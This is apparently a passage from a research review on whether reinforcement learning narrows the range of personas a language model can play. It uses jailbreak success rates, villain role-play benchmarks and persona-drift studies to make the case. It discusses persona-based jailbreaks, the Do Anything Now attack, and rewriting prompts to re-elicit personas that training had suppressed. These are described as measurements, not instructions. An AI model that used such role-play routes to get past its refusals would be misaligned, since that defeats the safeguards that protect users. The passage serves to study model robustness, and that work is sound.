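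The pliable assistant also takes the harmful role in 20 attempts and gives forbidden content in all of them. It ignores the role in the other 80 but still answers 40 of those requests as itself, so the jailbreak succeeds in 60% of attempts.

If training turned the careful actor into the rigid assistant, the jailbreak success rate would stay the same even though the model had lost most of its persona range. If training instead turned the careful actor into the pliable assistant, the success rate would rise by 50 percentage points while the range shrank. Someone who used the success rate to measure persona range would miss the first change and wrongly conclude that the range had grown in the second.

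Tests that use only harmless characters are also incomplete, because a model might play a convincing lighthouse keeper but refuse to voice any villain. Asking a villain harmless questions, such as how he takes his coffee, would test whether the model can play him.

### Results that would tell the explanations apart

The explanations for a rise in the attack success rate make different predictions about other tests:

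| Explanation | What else should change |
|---|---|
| More personas within reach | The model sustains more characters, harmless ones included, and is far from the Assistant when it gives harmful answers. |
| A more obliging assistant | It also agrees to more unreasonable requests of other kinds, while staying close to the Assistant. |
| A weaker refusal habit | It grants more harmful requests even without a persona, but is no more agreeable otherwise. |
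| A more capable answerer | It complies as often as before, and its answers are more useful. |

Asking a model to do impossible tasks would help identify an obliging assistant. Kabir and Tiganj found that their models trained to comply with harmful requests also claimed to have done things they had no means of doing. Counting the roles a model accepts is not enough to show a change of persona, because an obliging assistant may also agree to play more characters. A test would need to check whether the model keeps up a character's manner, values and aims, and ideally whether its internal activity moves away from the pattern associated with the Assistant.

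Repeated attempts matter here as much as they do for jailbreaks, because one failed prompt does not prove that a model cannot be made to adopt a persona. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop expressing certain personas, then had another model rewrite the prompts five times to try to elicit them again. The score for how well the training suppressed each persona fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for the sycophantic one and stayed at 100 for the impolite one.

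If a model has a low jailbreak success rate, the first step in explaining it is to run the model without its external filter. If the model still refuses harmful requests but convincingly plays both harmless characters and villains who are asked harmless questions, the range of personas it can play is largely intact. If it plays these characters badly too, a narrower range becomes more plausible. Running these tests on the same model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training had changed its persona range or only its refusals.

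## Direct measurements of persona range after reinforcement learning

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *PerMix-RLVR*. They trained one chat model in several ways and measured how well each version stayed in character. Reinforcement learning on correct answers slightly lowered its persona fidelity, supervised fine-tuning lowered it much more, and reinforcement learning with personas in the training prompts raised it. Other researchers have tested reasoning models on role-play or followed a model through its stages of training, and none found that rewarding correct answers leaves a model able to play only one character.

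### One chat model trained in several ways

Oh and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and another by RLVR. For a third, PerMix-RLVR, they put a randomly chosen persona, such as a chef, a conspiracy theorist or Harry Potter, at the start of each training prompt, but the reward still depended only on the answer.

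They tested each version with 16 personas that were not in the training set, including a lawyer, a carpenter, a kindergartener and someone "dumb and lazy". Their Persona Stability Score measures how much the choice of persona affects accuracy:

stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

A score of 1 means that the model is equally accurate with every persona. They measured persona fidelity with the PersonaGym benchmark. In its persona consistency task, the model answers questions about its assigned character, and judge models grade from 1 to 5 how well it maintains that identity.

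| Training | MATH500 accuracy, worst and best persona (%) | Stability, MATH500 | Stability, easy coding | Persona consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6, 46.0 | 0.619 | 0.741 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuning | 30.3, 37.2 | 0.805 | 0.750 | 2.53 |
| Fine-tuning, personas in prompts | 33.0, 35.3 | 0.880 | 0.750 | 2.88 |
| Fine-tuning, personas in prompts and solutions | 24.8, 41.2 | 0.591 | 0.743 | 3.31 |
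| RLVR | 34.0, 49.6 | 0.675 | 0.721 | 3.06 |
| PerMix-RLVR | 41.0, 48.6 | 0.818 | 0.767 | 3.41 |

The published stability scores differ slightly from the ratios of these accuracies, perhaps because of how the researchers averaged over repeated runs.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raised stability on MATH500 from 0.619 to 0.675 but lowered it on easy coding tasks from 0.741 to 0.721. Persona consistency fell from 3.19 to 3.06 after RLVR, compared with 2.53 after ordinary fine-tuning. PerMix-RLVR raised persona consistency to 3.41, although its reward didn't favour staying in character. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't in itself make a model worse at playing characters, and the prompts used in training also matter.

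A high stability score does not show that a model has a wide persona range. Ordinary fine-tuning raised stability on MATH500 more than RLVR did, largely because it made the model less accurate with its best personas. It also damaged persona consistency the most. Playing a persona well can lower the score, because a model that convincingly plays a kindergartener should fail at competition mathematics.

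Sample answers from the paper illustrate this conflict. Each model plays a kindergartener who has to find the distance between two points on a grid. The starting model gives the most believable but least useful answer, saying that its teacher has only taught it the numbers 1 to 10. The RLVR version begins with the same excuse, but then applies Pythagoras's theorem. The PerMix-RLVR version also solves the problem, but credits a friend with the hard part.

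### How reliable the drop is

The drop in persona consistency after RLVR is small enough to be noise. All of the paper's PersonaGym task scores are consistent with multiples of 1/32, so each is probably an average of 32 grades, one from each of two judge models for each of the 16 personas. If so, the fall from 3.19 to 3.06 is a total of four points across the 32 grades, which a few slightly harsher grades could produce. By the same count, the total fell 21 points after ordinary fine-tuning, and PerMix-RLVR scored 11 points higher than standard RLVR. Oh and colleagues give no error bars for these scores.

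Scores on PersonaGym's other tasks suggest that RLVR affected a character's voice more than its behaviour. The score for matching the character's way of speaking fell from 2.44 to 2.13. The scores for choosing fitting actions and for justifying them rose slightly, and the average over all five tasks rose from 2.76 to 2.79.

The rise in stability after RLVR is also uncertain, because it is smaller than the difference between two measurements of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B had a stability score of 0.619 before training in the main experiment, but Oh and colleagues report a score of 0.715 for it on MATH500 in a separate survey of released models.

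The training was also light. The researchers adjusted a small set of added weights during one pass through GSM8K, and average accuracy on that benchmark rose only from 83.5% to 86.1%. R1-Zero's abilities changed far more during its training, so the effect on its personas could also have been larger. The test also did not include villains or criminals, characters that jailbreaks often use.

Oh and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, with Llama 3.1 8B when both were playing kindergarteners solving MATH500 problems. A judge model found Llama more childlike in 50.2% of comparisons and Qwen in 33.0%, with the rest tied. The comparison is uncontrolled because the models come from different companies, and Qwen is four times as large and much better at mathematics, which by itself makes it less convincing as a kindergartener.

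### Why weaker styles survive

Oh and colleagues explain their results by treating RLVR as a filter on styles. They assume that a persona affects an answer only through its style, and that the checker ignores style. As in Cho and colleagues' formula, correct responses have a weight of exp(1/β) and incorrect ones a weight of 1. If a style succeeds on a problem with probability μ, its average weight is therefore

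μ × exp(1/β) + (1 − μ) = 1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) × μ.

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer a problem in a formal style, which succeeds 80% of the time, or a childlike one, which succeeds 20% of the time. If β is 1, exp(1/β) − 1 is about 1.718, so the weights are 2.375 for the formal style and 1.344 for the childlike one. After rescaling, the formal style's share rises from 50% to about 64%.

A smaller β strengthens the filter, but as β approaches zero, the shares only approach 80% and 20%, in proportion to the success rates. Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, has the same effect as lowering β, so it cannot push the shares past this limit on a single problem. A style disappears completely only if it never produces a correct answer.

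When the personas are in the training prompts, as in PerMix-RLVR, each persona's accuracy rises separately. A persona that starts with accuracy μ ends with

exp(1/β) × μ / (exp(1/β) × μ + 1 − μ).

With β at 1, one persona's accuracy rises from 80% to 92% and another's from 20% to 40%, which raises stability from 0.25 to 0.44. Oh and colleagues prove that, in the idealized case, this kind of training never lowers stability, and that stability approaches 1 as β approaches zero. In theory, then, a model could become equally accurate with every persona without losing any of them.

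The paper acknowledges that style and reasoning are harder to separate in real models. The theory also does not cover role-play, where the right answer depends on the character, so it does not predict the drop on PersonaGym.

### Rewards that favour a viewpoint or a role

The filter is much stronger when the reward depends on the perspective itself. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, then asked the models to answer from each side's point of view.

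With all three methods, more training pressure made the models worse at adopting the opposing view on request. In the Llama model trained longest by supervised fine-tuning, this ability fell almost to zero. The ability declined later in free-form answers, so some models that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases, the model could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the Llama models to recognize both sides' answers. This raised recognition and role adoption from near zero to over 90% and largely preserved the trained default. The recognition and role-adoption prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may reflect practice with that wording. Still, a model that fails to adopt a persona may need very little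 training to regain the ability.

Rewarding correct mathematics does not single out a viewpoint in this way, and it may even help a model recognize characters. *PersonaEval* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, was significantly better than Qwen2.5 at identifying which character was speaking. A Qwen model distilled from R1 was only slightly better than its base model. Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that recognizing a character and playing one are distinct but closely linked abilities.

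Reinforcement learning can also improve role-play directly. *Character-R1* (2026) trains models with verifiable rewards for role-play. This training raises Qwen2.5-7B's average score on a role-play benchmark from 3.726 to 3.832, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowers it to 3.589. Both methods raise Llama 3.2 3B's score, but reinforcement learning raises it more.

But a model can get better at playing individual characters without its characters becoming more varied. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,144 detailed personas and a personality questionnaire, and compared the answers with those of 2,058 people. Their coverage score is the share of people whose answers had a close match among the simulated personas. It was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.56 for a version fine-tuned on role-play, and 0.38 for HER-32B, a version trained by role-play fine-tuning and then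 reinforcement learning.

It is unclear whether reinforcement learning narrowed the model's range. Coverage fell, but HER-32B used more of the available answers than the fine-tuned version, and its answers varied in more independent ways. The two models may also differ in other ways, because Xiao and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version themselves to approximate HER-32B before reinforcement learning.

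### Olmo 3 through its stages of training

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses Olmo 3's published checkpoints to measure how each stage of training affects the variety of its responses. It reports that the RL-Zero models keep a median of 94% of the base model's diversity. In the Think line, the reinforcement learning stage makes responses more varied on most tasks, but the same method makes them less varied in the Instruct line. The paper suggests that Think has already lost so much diversity by this stage that reinforcement learning leaves room for exploration, while Instruct still has diversity to lose.

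*AntiPaSTO* (2026) finds a similar split with a method that tries to change a model's honesty by altering its internal activity. During the last stage of training, the score for how well this works rises from 1.2 to 6.4 for the 7B Think model and falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for the Instruct model. The paper describes all of these effects as small.

This pattern runs against the idea that a higher attack success rate indicates a wider persona range. Reinforcement learning made the Think models harder to jailbreak, yet they became more varied and easier to steer. The Instruct model changed in the opposite direction, becoming easier to jailbreak under most of the tests, less varied and harder to steer. This evidence is at most suggestive, because neither diversity nor steering towards honesty measures persona range directly.

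Olmo 3 7B's default persona changed mainly before reinforcement learning. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) classifies the personas the model adopts when it gives advice. The share of replies from a reassuring "Healer" persona was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after DPO and 74.0% for the final Instruct model, after reinforcement learning. These figures don't measure which personas the model can play on request.

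### Role-play by released reasoning models

Tests of released models give a less favourable picture of reasoning models, but mostly through distillation. Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, ran 24 models on six role-play benchmarks and concluded that reasoning models are poorly suited to the task. On CharacterEval, which has 77 characters and is in Chinese, all four models distilled from R1 scored lower than chat models of the same family and size:

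| Family and size | Chat model | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2.89 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.08 | 2.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.96 | 2.69 |
| Llama 70B | 2.90 | 2.63 |

An early version of QwQ-32B lost less, scoring 2.78. R1 scored 2.32, below GPT-4 Turbo's 2.52 and o1-mini's 2.56, but the study did not include V3 or GPT-4o. R1 scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo for consistency (3.02 against 2.90), so its low average did not come from dropping its character. Its largest deficit was in fluency (2.29 against 3.03).

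Some of R1's other results look unreliable. It answered only 47.2% of English questions about a character's knowledge correctly, while the four models distilled from it answered 80% to 97% correctly. R1 is unlikely to be so much worse at this than its distilled models, so the test may have scored its answers incorrectly.

Feng and colleagues also asked 17 chat models to think step by step before replying in character. This tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. In the failures they examined, the model had either divided its attention between reasoning and acting or slipped into a formal style. In Xiao and colleagues' test, by contrast, turning off Qwen3-32B's thinking did not change its coverage or its fidelity to assigned traits.

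### Playing villains

Villains are a better test of the range that matters for jailbreaks, because their aims conflict with the Assistant's. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model looked for lapses in character and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

5 − 0.5 × (sum of severities) − 0.1 × (highest severity) + 0.15 × (number of turns spoken).

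For example, a portrayal with one lapse of severity 3 and one of severity 1 over four turns scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed characters and egoists, so the models had trouble with selfishness as well as malice. They often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two scheming rulers into a shouting match.

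The reasoning models played villains at least as well as their predecessors. R1 scored 2.62, compared with 2.41 for V3, and o3 scored 2.70, compared with 2.65 for a version of GPT-4o. Yi and colleagues also tested seven hybrid models with thinking on and off. The average villain score was 2.59 without thinking and 2.57 with it, and three of the seven models scored higher with thinking.

R1's lead over V3 fits the prediction that reinforcement learning weakens the assistant persona, but other differences in their training could also explain it. o3 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, yet it played villains at least as well, which is harder to reconcile with a simple link between jailbreaks and personas. The gap of 0.05 is too small to show that o3 is the better actor, but it seems possible to train a model to refuse harmful requests without making it a worse one.

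### Persona drift and jailbreaks under different objectives

Persona and jailbreak vulnerability can also change independently during training. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models with six training objectives while keeping the task data and other settings the same. None of the objectives was RLVR, but one adds the kind of divergence penalty that RLVR often uses. They tested the models with five jailbreaks, including Do Anything Now and a simpler role-play prompt, and used questionnaires to measure narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

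Llama 3.1 8B's answers changed little early in training on GSM8K. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, supervised fine-tuning had produced the largest shift towards dark traits, even though the training data contained only ordinary mathematics. Neither the model trained with the divergence penalty nor the one trained with ORPO, a method that combines fine-tuning with comparisons between safe and unsafe responses, showed a measurable shift.

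The Do Anything Now jailbreak worked better the longer models were trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO, and it worked least well after ORPO. Averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of training, attacks on the GSM8K models succeeded 6.8% of the time after ORPO and 8.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The divergence penalty kept the model's measured personality stable, but its average attack success rate was 11.5%, the highest of the six objectives.

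Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model does not learn it as a default. At large amounts of training, jailbreak success rose less with this method than with supervised fine-tuning, but the model's dark traits increased almost as much. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured only the model's default personality, not its persona range.
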